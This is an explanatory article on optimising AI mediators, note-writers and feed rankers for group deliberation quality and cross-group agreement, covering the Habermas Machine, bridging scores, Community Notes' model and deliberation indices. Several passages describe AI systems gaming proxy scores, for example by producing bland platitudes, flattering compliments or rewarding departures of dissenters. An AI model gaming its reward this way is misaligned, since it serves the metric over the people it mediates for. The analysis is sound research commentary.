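# Optimising AI systems on the quality of group deliberation and on agreement across divided groups

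## What it means to optimise an AI system on the quality of a group process

Optimising an AI system means adjusting it, or choosing among its outputs, to raise a score. For a chatbot, the score usually comes from individuals who say which of two replies they prefer, and for a social media feed, from clicks, shares and viewing time. In a smaller line of work, the score comes from a group: whether people who disagree can accept the same text, how well a discussion among them went, or what they think of each other afterwards. Researchers have applied this to AI mediators that draft joint statements, AI writers of fact-checking notes, chat assistants that help people argue, and the ranking of posts and comments. The wider aim is deliberation quality, meaning how well a group gives reasons, listens, includes its members and forms considered judgements. Nobody can measure that directly, so every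 system relies on indicators of it.

Deliberation here means people working something out with each other. OpenAI uses the term "deliberative alignment" for a separate subject, training a single model to reason over written safety rules before it answers.

### A statement for a divided group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe an early system of this kind that they built at DeepMind. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their views on policy questions, and a language model drafted a group statement meant to express what the members could jointly endorse. One question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and the model worked from three opinions. The first person was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and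 better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and deaths. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The group statement said current limits were appropriate and called for stricter enforcement near pedestrians and more education about the effects of driving too fast.

Behind that statement stood 15 discarded ones. The writing model, which had 70 billion parameters, produced 16 candidates. A second model took the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and returned a number that predicted how far that member would agree. The system averaged these numbers over the group and kept the candidate with the highest average. For a question $q$, members' opinions $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and a predictor $r$, the chosen statement is

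$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s \in \{s_1,\dots,s_{16}\}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(q, o_i, s)$$

The quantity after "arg max" is the objective, which the procedure tries to maximise. The predictor $r$ is a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. Its predictions are then used to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Best-of-n selection means generating n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. The averaging is an aggregation rule, a formula or voting method that combines many people's ratings or rankings into one result.

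The choice of aggregation rule can change which statement wins. Suppose four members of a group would give a candidate statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would give it 1, while all five would give another statement 5. Under a rule that averages the ratings, the first statement wins by 5.8 to 5. Under a rule that counts only the lowest rating, the second wins by 5 to 1. Bakker and colleagues compared rules of both types and found no reliable difference in people's ratings, apparently because the statements that raised the average also tended to raise the lowest rating.

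To train the reward model, the researchers had each participant rate six candidate statements on a seven-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into pairs, discarded the ties, and trained the model to predict which statement in a pair someone with that person's opinion would prefer. Most training on human feedback works the same way. People judge a sample of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then use the predictions in place of human judgements. They can use them to choose among finished drafts, as here, or to adjust the writing model so that it produces high-scoring text more often, which is reinforcement learning.

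On questions where the members started on different sides, a statement from the system got at least mild agreement from everyone in 40.8 per cent of rounds. It is unclear how much the selection step contributed to this. In the researchers' regression, moving from a prompted model to one fine-tuned on well-rated statements had a coefficient of 0.40, while moving from a single draft to the best of 16 had a coefficient of only 0.12. Selection seems to have mattered more in a successor, the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that predicting and aggregating the members' rankings was the main reason the machine's statements were so highly endorsed.

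### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Predicted agreement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. The two can differ because the reward model mispredicts people's ratings, or because a high rating, even if predicted correctly, need not mean what the designers hope. In the speed-limit case, two of the three writers had asked for at least some limits to come down, but the group statement contains no such request. They might still have rated it well because it is moderate, reads smoothly and mentions fuel and pollution. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since their best system also earned more top marks for quality and they could not say exactly why people preferred its statements.

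The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher then at Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a familiar example in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). In 2012, YouTube changed its main business measure from the number of views to the time spent watching, which encouraged people to make longer videos. Longer viewing had been a sign that people valued a video, but it became something video makers tried to produce.

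Machine optimisation adds a further difficulty because it searches for high-scoring texts. Any reward model overrates some texts, and as the number of drafts grows from one to 16 to 16,000, the top-scoring draft is increasingly likely to get part of its score from the model's error. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

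A system optimised on a group objective can score highly by avoiding the dispute. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, point out that a platform could record more approval across political lines by promoting puppy videos, with no effect on political discussion. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, expect AI-written fact-checking notes to drift similarly towards a bland style they call "optimally inoffensive". They also fear that the notes could become persuasive and seem neutral without being accurate, which would be more harmful.

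### What designers score, and where the score acts

A designer can score three quite different things: a text that the group receives, the conduct of the conversation, or the state of the group afterwards. The Habermas Machine scores texts. Members send it their opinions and later their critiques, and it returns a statement. Tessler and colleagues say that it does not manage live discussion, for example by keeping speaking time fair. It could therefore produce a widely endorsed statement for people who had never talked to each other.

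Process measures, such as conduct scores, record how a discussion went, for instance how respectful it was or how often people gave reasons. Outcome measures record what the discussion produced, such as agreement, accuracy or changed views. They include ratings of a group statement and surveys of the group after the discussion.

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) shows that a political conversation can improve without bringing people closer on policy. In its trial, one person in a divisive online conversation had a chat assistant that suggested messages, which that person could accept, modify or ignore. The partner then reported a better conversation, and both people became more willing to let political opponents state and advocate their views. Neither person's policy positions moved, so the trial would have looked like a failure if the researchers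 had measured only convergence on policy.

The state of the group is closest to what most designers care about, but it is also the hardest to optimise. Ovadya and Thorburn discuss the "feeling thermometer", a survey in which people rate two political parties from 0 to 100 and the gap between the ratings is treated as a measure of hostility. A platform could run this survey after showing someone a batch of posts and credit or blame the posts accordingly. But such measures can conflict. They cite one study in which the same intervention lowered hostility towards the other party and raised support for political violence, and no formula settles whether that counts as progress. Many projects therefore optimise a text and survey the people only as a check. With the Habermas Machine, for example, groups ended less divided than they began, but the system selected statements by predicted agreement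 with them.

The score can act in different places too:

- In training, it changes the model that writes. Li and colleagues propose to predict how various types of rater would judge a note, combine the predictions into one score, and use that score as the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).
- In selection among outputs, the writing model stays as it is and the score picks a draft. Bakker and colleagues liked this arrangement partly because it let them change the aggregation rule without retraining.
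- In ranking, the score decides which of other people's contributions get seen. Community Notes, the system on X that attaches explanatory notes to posts, publishes a note when raters who have disagreed in the past both find it helpful, as Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*, explain.

Ranking differs from the other two because the people who produce the content can see what does well and adapt to it to serve their own aims. Ovadya and Thorburn also distinguish numbers used to rank individual items (signals) from numbers used to judge a whole system (metrics). A company might use a metric to compare two versions of its feed in an experiment without using it to rank posts.

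### Why one person's approval or attention falls short

Bakker and colleagues contrast their work with the practice of tuning language models to a single "prototypical user". They think this practice is reasonable for summarising an article, because the article determines what a correct summary contains. It makes less sense for a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. Two people who disagree on that question can each give top marks to a reply that flatters their own view, and their ratings will not show that the replies have left them with less to say to each other.

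Ovadya argues that feeds reward divisive content. Platforms rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them, and divisive and sensational material draws engagement because people have good evolutionary reasons to attend to threats and enemies. The ranking then gives that material more attention, so anyone who wants money, status or power, including politicians and journalists, learns to produce it. Ovadya can cite studies in which moral-emotional language and attacks on an opposing group increased engagement. The claim that ranking makes society more divided is much less secure. Ovadya calls his own account simplified, and he and Thorburn later wrote that researchers still dispute how far digital communication causes the rise in hostility between parties.

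His argument against the popular alternatives is stronger because it is about incentives. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most. Letting users pick their own ranking algorithm changes what each of them reads, but a politician still gains by writing for the angriest audience. On this view no ranking is neutral, so a platform might as well choose deliberately what it rewards.

### Bridging as a design goal

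Ovadya proposed rewarding the opposite behaviour. He sketched the idea in a Belfer Center blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (February 2022), and expanded it that May into the report that defined bridging-based ranking as ranking that "rewards behavior that bridges divides". The report illustrates it with a toy platform that has a green party and a blue party. When Igor, a green, opens his feed, an engagement-based ranking favours posts that other greens liked, regardless of whether blues liked them. A bridging-based ranking puts first the one post that members of both parties liked, although no green wrote it, and puts the most divisive post last.

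The practice existed before it had this name. Ovadya cited two earlier examples: Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, and Polis, a platform where participants vote on each other's comments, which had informed policy in Taiwan. He added the claim that both were examples of the same practice, and that large platforms should use it by default.

*Bridging Systems*, by Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, defines the goal of bridging as an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A system is bridging to the degree that it causes such an increase. According to the paper, nobody can apply this standard directly. Designers can instead compute a heuristic such as "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. Another heuristic, showing people more content from the other side,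 has weaker support, and some research suggests that it can make relations worse.

Ovadya and Thorburn set out critics' objections to this goal. Destructive conflict has sometimes driven social change, so a system that dampens it could protect an unjust status quo. Left and right may also share a prejudice against a small minority, in which case a post expressing that prejudice would bridge the two groups. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that, because of this second problem, designers may need further constraints on which bridges to encourage. In 2022, Ovadya proposed letting representative panels of citizens choose the ranking, with the freedom to reject bridging altogether.

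A bridging score, in the narrow sense, is a number that is high only when people who usually disagree approve of the same item. The average that Bakker and colleagues used is not quite a bridging score, because four enthusiasts can outweigh one dissenter. Platforms use different formulas. Polis multiplies the approval rates of the groups it finds among its voters, while Remesh, a similar service, takes the lowest approval rate of any group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) notes that the concept still lacks a fully rigorous definition.

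Anyone who builds such a system therefore has to define what they want from the group, measure it, optimise the measure, check the result by other means, and protect the score from people who try to game it. For the speed-limit group, they have to decide whether a statement may leave out a request that two of the three writers made. They then need a question whose answers would reflect the omission, and they have to choose whether to optimise the average rating or the lowest. To check the result, they might ask the writers a week later whether the statement still represents their views. They also have to guard against a member who realises that exaggerating his dislike of a draft could shift the average in his favour.

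## Deciding what counts as good deliberation and measuring it

What to measure in a group depends on what deliberation is for, and political theorists disagree about that. For the speed-limit group, a system would have a different task under each common answer. If the purpose is to give reasons, the system should raise the share of claims that people back with an argument. If it is equal voice, the system should even out who speaks and whose points others take up. If it is mutual understanding, the system should leave the three writers able to explain why they disagree, even if none of them changes their mind. If it is better-informed judgement, the system should help them reach final views that take account of facts they had not considered before, such as accident figures. If it is consensus, the system should look for the text that most of them will sign.

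These aims conflict. Optimising a mediator for consensus favours leaving out the request for lower limits, because including it may reduce approval, while optimising for mutual understanding favours stating it prominently. An experiment can show which design produces more approval or more understanding, but not which of the two a designer should want. Nor can a designer assume that good discussion leads to good decisions. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, note that theorists dispute this and treat it as a question for research. Bächtiger and Beste (2017), in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians*, add that high-quality deliberation sometimes conflicts with democratic principles, so they ask where a political system needs it and where it does not.

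James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, describes a related conflict as a trilemma. A democratic process should count everyone equally, include as many people as possible and get them to think the issue through, but it is hard to do all three at once. Tessler and colleagues give the usual examples. A mass vote is equal and inclusive but requires no deliberation. An open online forum can be inclusive and deliberative, but people with better access or organisation count for more. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and answers a survey before and after. This provides equality and deliberation but is hard to extend to very large numbers of people.

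AI mediators attract interest partly because software can process thousands of opinions at once, which eases the limit on participation. A designer would have to measure whether equality and deliberation persist at that scale, and the available instruments do not measure both equally well.

### Coding what people say

The standard instrument for coding transcripts is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen and colleagues designed with parliaments in mind. Its categories come from the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences after a free exchange of reasons. Coders go through a debate speech by speech and code each passage that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done, in seven categories.

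| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision interrupts the speech | 1: normal participation |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: mentions the interests of particular groups | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect toward groups | 0: only negative statements about those a policy would help | 2: at least one positive statement |
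| Respect toward demands | 0: only negative statements about other people's proposals | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position | 2: offers a compromise that fits the agenda |

Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. Jane Griffiths, a Labour member, said that Conservative governments had treated whole groups in society with contempt. Robert Syms, a Conservative, interrupted to ask whether the position of women was not better than ever and had not improved over the past 20 years, especially under Conservative governments. Griffiths replied that if he saw reason for complacency, she disagreed.

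She gets 0 for respect toward counterarguments, because she appears to answer Syms but never addresses his claim that things have improved. She gets 1 for participation, because she did not complain when he interrupted her. She gets 0 for constructive politics, like every other speaker in the debate, and 0 under content for referring to particular groups, as did all 56 coded speeches. She gets at least 1 for respect toward groups, because the coders found no openly disrespectful statement about a group anywhere in the debate. The two remaining codes depend on her proposal, which is not in this excerpt. On a strict reading of the rules, a coder would skip Syms's question because it contains no proposal, although it is the only point in the exchange where one person tests another's claim.

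A few more words would have moved Griffiths from the bottom of the counterargument scale to the top. When another Conservative raised a concern about pension funding, the minister, Harriet Harman, replied that she "raises an important issue" which a review was discussing with actuaries. Harman got a 3, though she engaged with the argument little more than Griffiths did. The score stays at 3 under the rules even if the speaker adds negative remarks. A language model trained to score well on this code could learn to open every message with a compliment, and one trained on the justification code could attach two reasons to every proposal, even when nobody had asked for them.

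Two of the index's designers coded the debate separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5 per cent. This slightly overstates the index's reliability, because every speech got the same code on three of the nine items they judged. Without those items, the rate is 87 per cent. The coders agreed least on the level of justification, the category closest to what most people mean by giving reasons. Agreement there was 73 per cent, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is respectable, but coders who had not helped to design the index might agree less often.

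The DQI's seven categories may not all measure the same thing. In the nine speeches where the coders could compare five of them, respect toward demands correlated negatively with the other four (−0.43 to −0.83). Nine speeches are weak evidence, and the designers suspect that Britain's adversarial politics or the recent change of government contributed to the result. They left that category out and added up three or four of the others. They also acknowledge that the DQI ignores sincerity, humour, tone of voice and people who never got the chance to speak. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research has not produced thresholds for high and low quality, so researchers can rank two debates without knowing whether either was good.

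### Comparing reasons with preferences

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) object that the DQI measures good procedure but not whether participants weighed the relevant considerations. Their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures the outcome of deliberation, using surveys instead of a transcript. Each participant sorts about 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a short list of policy options.

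One of their cases is a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. The statements included claims that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs and that the track mattered because it gave quick access to remote areas. The options ranged from laying bitumen to closing the road.

For every pair of participants, the researchers compute how closely the two agree on the considerations and how closely they agree on the options. The two figures should match. People who see the reefs and the tourism alike should want similar things done with the road, and people who see them differently should differ about the road to a similar degree. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the group score as

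$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\right|$$

where $C_i$ and $P_i$ are person $i$'s answers on considerations and preferences, $\rho$ is a rank correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. Suppose two jurors correlate at 0.8 on considerations but only 0.1 on the options. Their gap is 0.7, which pulls the score down. Two jurors who disagree equally on both, at −0.5 and −0.5, have no gap and count as perfectly consistent. An average gap of zero gives a DRI of 1, and an average gap of 0.5 gives 0.

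The index therefore tracks what theorists call meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the choice. People can share this understanding and still disagree about the choice, so the index does not reward consensus as such. In Queensland the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49, so on this formula the average gap fell from about 0.54 to 0.26. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that the jurors had agreed on many considerations from the start, but misleading claims from environmental and development interests had divided them over the road.

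The DRI rose in 16 of 19 forums. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated gained 0.19 and 0.24, while a control group that only took the surveys lost 0.12. This is good evidence that the index responds to deliberation and not just to answering the same questions twice. However, each issue needs its own set of statements, so scores from different topics are not directly comparable. Also, only 387 of the 722 participants in the 19 forums supplied the answers used in the analysis.

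The DRI can also rise when members simply conform on both the considerations and the options, and a group whose members all give identical answers scores a perfect 1. If they conform only on the options, their considerations no longer match their preferences and the score drops, which Niemeyer and colleagues see as a strength of the index. The researchers reply to the concern about conformity that participants fill in the surveys privately, and that the pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent. They doubt that participants merely adopt an expert's view of the issue, because a well-run forum presents competing advocates. That argument may be weaker for an AI mediator that gives everyone the same summary.

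The score can also rise when people leave. In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics left once they realised their views would not prevail, and the DRI improved afterwards. A system optimised on the DRI would therefore be rewarded for driving dissenters away.

Flechtner therefore adds a measure of diversity, the average distance between participants' survey answers, and applies all three kinds of measure to groups of five language models. In 1,980 discussions of 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, the models matched people on procedural quality. Their DRI gains were small and came mostly on tractable questions, and they started with about a third of the diversity of human groups. This is a clear case of high procedural quality without much joint reasoning. The discussions were between models, but Flechtner cites research on human forums in which procedure and substance also diverged.

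### Asking participants and counting words

A simpler method is to ask people how the discussion went, as Argyle and colleagues did with the partners of people who used their chat assistant. Participants know things a transcript does not contain, such as whether they felt anyone had listened. But they can enjoy a conversation in which nobody challenged them, so a system could raise their ratings by being agreeable.

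Deliberative polls survey people's opinions before and after deliberation, to find out what they think once they have had the chance to consider an issue. But a change of opinion is weak evidence of better judgement. Niemeyer and colleagues note that it can come from group polarisation, in which like-minded people push each other towards more extreme views.

Measured rates of consensus depend heavily on the rules for counting it. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) examined 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle with a correct answer. Between 24 and 57 per cent of the groups reached full consensus, depending on the scoring definition. About a fifth of the participants had never posted anything, so researchers have to decide whether silence counts as agreement. When Shao replayed the discussions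 with language-model agents, the agents agreed more often than the people had, but their agreement did not correspond to accuracy.

Equality of speaking is the easiest thing to compute. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) uses it, among other measures, to describe 100 committee meetings of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In one meeting the chair spoke 60.5 per cent of all the words. The most balanced meeting had a Gini coefficient of 0.20, on a scale where 0 means everyone spoke equally and values near 1 mean one person did nearly all the talking. But only five of that meeting's eight participants spoke. If the coefficient covers just those five, counting the other three as zeros would raise it to 0.5, and the meeting would no longer look unusually equal. Even a correct coefficient does not measure whether anyone took up what the quieter members said.

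### Language models as coders

Hand-coding is too slow and expensive for steering a live discussion or training a model, so researchers have tried to automate it. Behrendt and colleagues built AQuA (2024) by combining several add-ons to BERT, an earlier language model, and training them on codes that people had assigned. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024), Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, without further training. They gave it a statement from a video discussion and everything said before it on that topic, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Eight research assistants rated the same 30 statements.

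The human assistants agreed only weakly or moderately with each other, with values from 0.45 to 0.61 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. On every criterion, GPT-4's ratings were closer to the average of the other assistants than a single assistant's typically were, although the average of three assistants was closer still. GPT-4 gave lower marks than people did for supporting examples (2.50 against 3.14) and higher marks for building on earlier statements (4.03 against 3.79). Using it to code a 45-minute discussion cost less than four dollars.

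The question Gelauff and colleagues used to measure justification is also a problem. They asked whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". Under the DQI, a claim supported only by illustrations is coded 1 (inferior justification), while a claim with one complete argument and no anecdote is coded 2. The two measures of justification could therefore rank the same pair of speeches in opposite orders.

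Gelauff and colleagues used the ratings to evaluate nudges, short pop-up messages that the platform sent to people who had gone three minutes without asking to speak. The platform withheld some nudges at random. People asked to speak within 30 seconds in 10.4 per cent of cases when a nudge was sent and 6.4 per cent when it was withheld, and GPT-4 rated the contributions that followed about equally in both cases. This is a sensible use of imperfect ratings, since any constant bias affects both sides of the comparison.

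More recent work applies newer models to the DQI itself. Bosley (2025), whose results Shizgal and colleagues report, prompted a model with a few coded examples and got agreement comparable to human coders'. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) adapts the index to online chat. A language model scores each relevant message in three runs. The researchers compared its scores with a second model's and with human checks on 108 messages, and they report high consistency. They replaced the participation category with "conversational engagement", which fits a chat better but no longer measures whether a person was free to speak.

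Shizgal and colleagues went further and had a model write the codebook. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, either academic papers on deliberation or ten Knesset transcripts, and used a related Google tool to combine the two. Several other models then scored the 100 meetings. The models agreed with each other most when they used codebooks drawn from transcripts. All the codebooks, including an adapted DQI, had rank correlations above 0.58 with a separate quality score. Another language model produced that score by marking each three-turn window as good or bad, and human annotators validated its assessments. A correlation of about 0.6 with another model's ratings gives the codebooks some support, but it is a weak basis for training a system on them.

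The unit of scoring also matters. A typical segment in this study had about 1,340 words and an average turn had 26, so each score covers roughly 50 turns. One speaker's failure to answer one question, for which Griffiths lost points in the Commons, could easily have no visible effect on the average.

Shizgal and colleagues treat agreement between models as a sign of reliability, reasoning that models from different companies have different biases. But Flechtner cites research by Song and colleagues indicating that model judges can agree because they all respond to the same surface features. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites a further test with 2,000 expert evaluations, in which model judges consistently overrated answers written by models. The risk of biased scoring is greatest when an AI assistant writes part of the discussion, because an automated coder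 may then rate the assistant's messages highly for their style. Human coders need to check a sample of the assistant's messages, and a sample from ordinary human debate can't replace it.

### The dispute over consensus

The DQI gives credit for attempts at compromise, whether or not they succeed. Steenbergen and colleagues regard consensus as something participants should aim for but often cannot achieve. An AI mediator that selects statements by predicted approval optimises for agreement itself, which several critics think is a mistake.

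Volpe (2025), as Zaghouani summarises the argument, uses Habermas's own work to criticise the Habermas Machine. On this reading, Habermas never said that discussion should be steered towards consensus, and optimising for it conflicts with people's autonomy in working out their own views. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation rule each reflect a view of what deliberation should accomplish, so a mediator cannot be neutral. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, warns in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Habermas Machine risks becoming a "consensus machine". He notes that its users deal with software and not with each other, and that the study behind it measured agreement and endorsement but not respect, trust or empathy between participants. The complaint about measurement is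 fair, and a later study could fix it with a few survey questions. Sætra also argues, without testing it, that the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction of direct contact.

Tessler and colleagues, who built the mediator, have a reasonable answer to part of this. The mediator only drafts statements, so people can still discuss the issue directly with each other. They also point out that the aggregation rule is explicit, so a designer can change it to give minorities more weight. The system still isn't neutral, but people can inspect one of its value judgements. A widely endorsed statement also need not decide anything. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. They would use AI summaries to help a public understand itself, never as binding decisions, and would have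 the summaries set out irreconcilable disagreements as well as common ground.

Zaghouani proposes to build this into the score. A candidate statement $s$ would receive

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{Endorse}(s) + \beta\,\mathrm{Coverage}(s) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Diversity}(s) - \delta\,\mathrm{Erasure}(s)$$

Coverage is high when the text reflects each main cluster of opinion, diversity gives extra weight to minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for omitting important critiques. If the speed-limit writers had marked the request for lower limits as important, their group statement would have lost points for leaving it out. The weights are another normative choice, and Zaghouani wants participants' representatives to help set the weights' permitted ranges before discussion starts. The design is still a proposal without trial results. Because it computes coverage from the similarity in meaning between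 clauses and contributions, a mediator could gain points by mentioning a minority view in passing.

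## Scoring agreement across divided groups

Suppose 100 people use an online consultation to vote on comments about speed limits. Eighty of them form camp A, which mostly wants lower limits, and the other 20 form camp B, which mostly does not. Comment P proposes a 20 mph limit on every residential road. All of camp A approves of it, but only a fifth of camp B does. Comment Q proposes 20 mph limits outside schools, with cameras to enforce them, and 80 per cent of each camp approves. Comment Z is an empty platitude, "Road safety matters to all of us", and 82 per cent of each camp approves. (Treat the rates as averages over many such votes, since 82 per cent of 20 people is not a whole number.)

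A plain average over all 100 people ranks P first because camp A is four times the size of camp B, so its support outweighs the objections of 16 people. Bridging scores remove the advantage of size. The table compares the plain average with three bridging scores: the lowest approval rate in any camp, the product of the camps' rates, and the height of a fitted line, which is the idea behind Community Notes.

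| Comment | Camp A | Camp B | Plain average | Minimum | Product | Line at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (20 mph everywhere) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Q (20 mph at schools) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Z (platitude) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

All three bridging scores rank P last and Z first. They depend only on who approves of a comment, not on its content, so a platitude that offends nobody scores higher than a proposal that a council could act on. The margin is tiny here, but it matters more once developers train a model to maximise such a score.

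### The minimum and the product

Remesh uses the lowest approval among the camps, so only the least satisfied camp affects the score. If camp A's approval of Q rose from 0.80 to 1.00, Q's score would stay at 0.80.

Polis uses the product, a measure that Small and colleagues described in 2021. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the calculation. For each opinion group $g$, Polis takes the number of people who agreed with a comment, $a_g$, and the number who voted on it, $v_g$, and computes

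$$\prod_{g} \frac{a_g + 1}{v_g + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate when there are few votes. A group that has not voted gets an estimate of 0.5, and a group in which two people have voted and both agreed gets 0.75 instead of 1. With 80 and 20 votes the effect is small: Q falls from 0.64 to 0.61, P rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and their order stays the same.

The Computational Democracy Project designed the measure to counter the tyranny of the majority. Even one small group united against a comment can keep the comment's score low when everyone else supports it, but the smoothing weakens this effect for very small groups. A group's term falls to about 0.05 if twenty people all disagree, but only to 0.20 if three do.

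When there are two camps, the unsmoothed product is the share of cross-camp pairs in which both people approve. The example contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 possible pairs with one person from each camp. Both people approve of Q in 64 × 16 = 1,024 of those pairs, which is 64 per cent.

This can give odd results when the camps differ in size. A fourth comment, R, is approved by 60 of the 80 people in camp A and all 20 in camp B, the same total as Q. Q scores higher on the minimum, by 0.80 to 0.75, but R scores higher on the product, by 0.75 to 0.64, because it has more approving pairs (1,200). Blair and colleagues give a starker case, with groups of 70 and 30 per cent and a comment that 60 per cent of everyone approves. The product is highest when the whole smaller group approves and only three in seven of the larger group do. A comment that most of the larger group has not approved can therefore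 score higher on the product than one that 60 per cent of each group approves.

Blair and colleagues trace the conflict to two ideas of what bridging is. A comment scores highest on the minimum when its supporters are split between the groups in proportion to the groups' sizes, and highest on the product when it connects as many pairs of people across the divide as possible. Both ideas are reasonable, but a platform has to choose one.

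Product scores also fall as the number of groups grows. A comment with 80 per cent approval in every group gets 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Scores from different Polis conversations are therefore hard to compare.

### The Community Notes model

Community Notes does not sort people into camps. It gives each person a rater factor, a number for their viewpoint that it infers from their past ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which they built at Twitter before the company became X. Raters mark a note as helpful (1) or not helpful (0), and a later version of the form added "somewhat helpful" (0.5). The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

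$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $\mu$, the global intercept, is the general tendency of raters to mark notes as helpful.
- $i_u$, the rater intercept, is how lenient this rater is compared with others.
- $i_n$, the note intercept, is the part of the note's ratings that viewpoint and leniency do not explain. The system uses it as the note's helpfulness score.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the rater factor and the note factor. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign, so the model predicts a higher rating when a note leans the rater's way and a lower one when it leans the other way.

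The model starts with a large, mostly blank table of ratings and adjusts its numbers for all raters and notes together until its predictions fit the ratings that exist. People who have rated the same notes in the same way end up with similar factors, although nobody has labelled which notes lean left or which raters are conservative. This technique is called matrix factorisation. Streaming services use it to predict which films each viewer will like, whereas Community Notes discards the personal part of the prediction and keeps one score per note for everybody.

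*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a single note as a line on a graph, once the rater factors are known. Each rating is a point, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis, and a straight line is fitted to the points. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is the note intercept.

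This example places camp A at −0.5 and camp B at +0.5 and leaves out the other intercepts for now. P's ratings average 1.00 in camp A and 0.20 in camp B, so its line slopes steeply down and has a value of 0.60 at position 0. Q's line is flat at 0.80 and Z's is flat at 0.82. The size of the camps makes no difference, because a line fitted to ratings at only two positions passes through the average at each.

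In this example the height at zero is the midpoint of the two camps' rates, so it penalises low support in one camp less than the minimum does. A comment liked by all of camp A and 62 per cent of camp B would score 0.81 and beat Q, even though camp B likes Q much more. A high note intercept therefore does not guarantee equal support on both sides, so X has added a separate check. According to Selvam and colleagues, a note can appear only if it has at least four "helpful" ratings from raters with negative factors and at least four from raters with positive factors.

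### Penalties and the 0.40 threshold

Many notes get ratings from only one side. If everyone who rates a note is at −0.5, the points form a single column, and lines of any slope fit them equally well. The ratings alone then can't be used to distinguish a good note from a partisan one.

Wojcik and colleagues resolve this with regularisation, which means adding a penalty for large numbers to the prediction error. If $e_{un}$ is the gap between a rating and the model's prediction of it, the model minimises

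$$\sum e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to the note itself.

Suppose only camp A has rated a note, and its ratings are 0.7 higher than the global and rater intercepts predict. If the model has to match those ratings exactly at the lowest penalty, the note intercept is 0.31 and shared viewpoint accounts for the remaining 0.39. With equal penalties, the note intercept would be 0.56. Community Notes publishes a note when its intercept reaches 0.40, so in this case the uneven penalties alone prevent publication.

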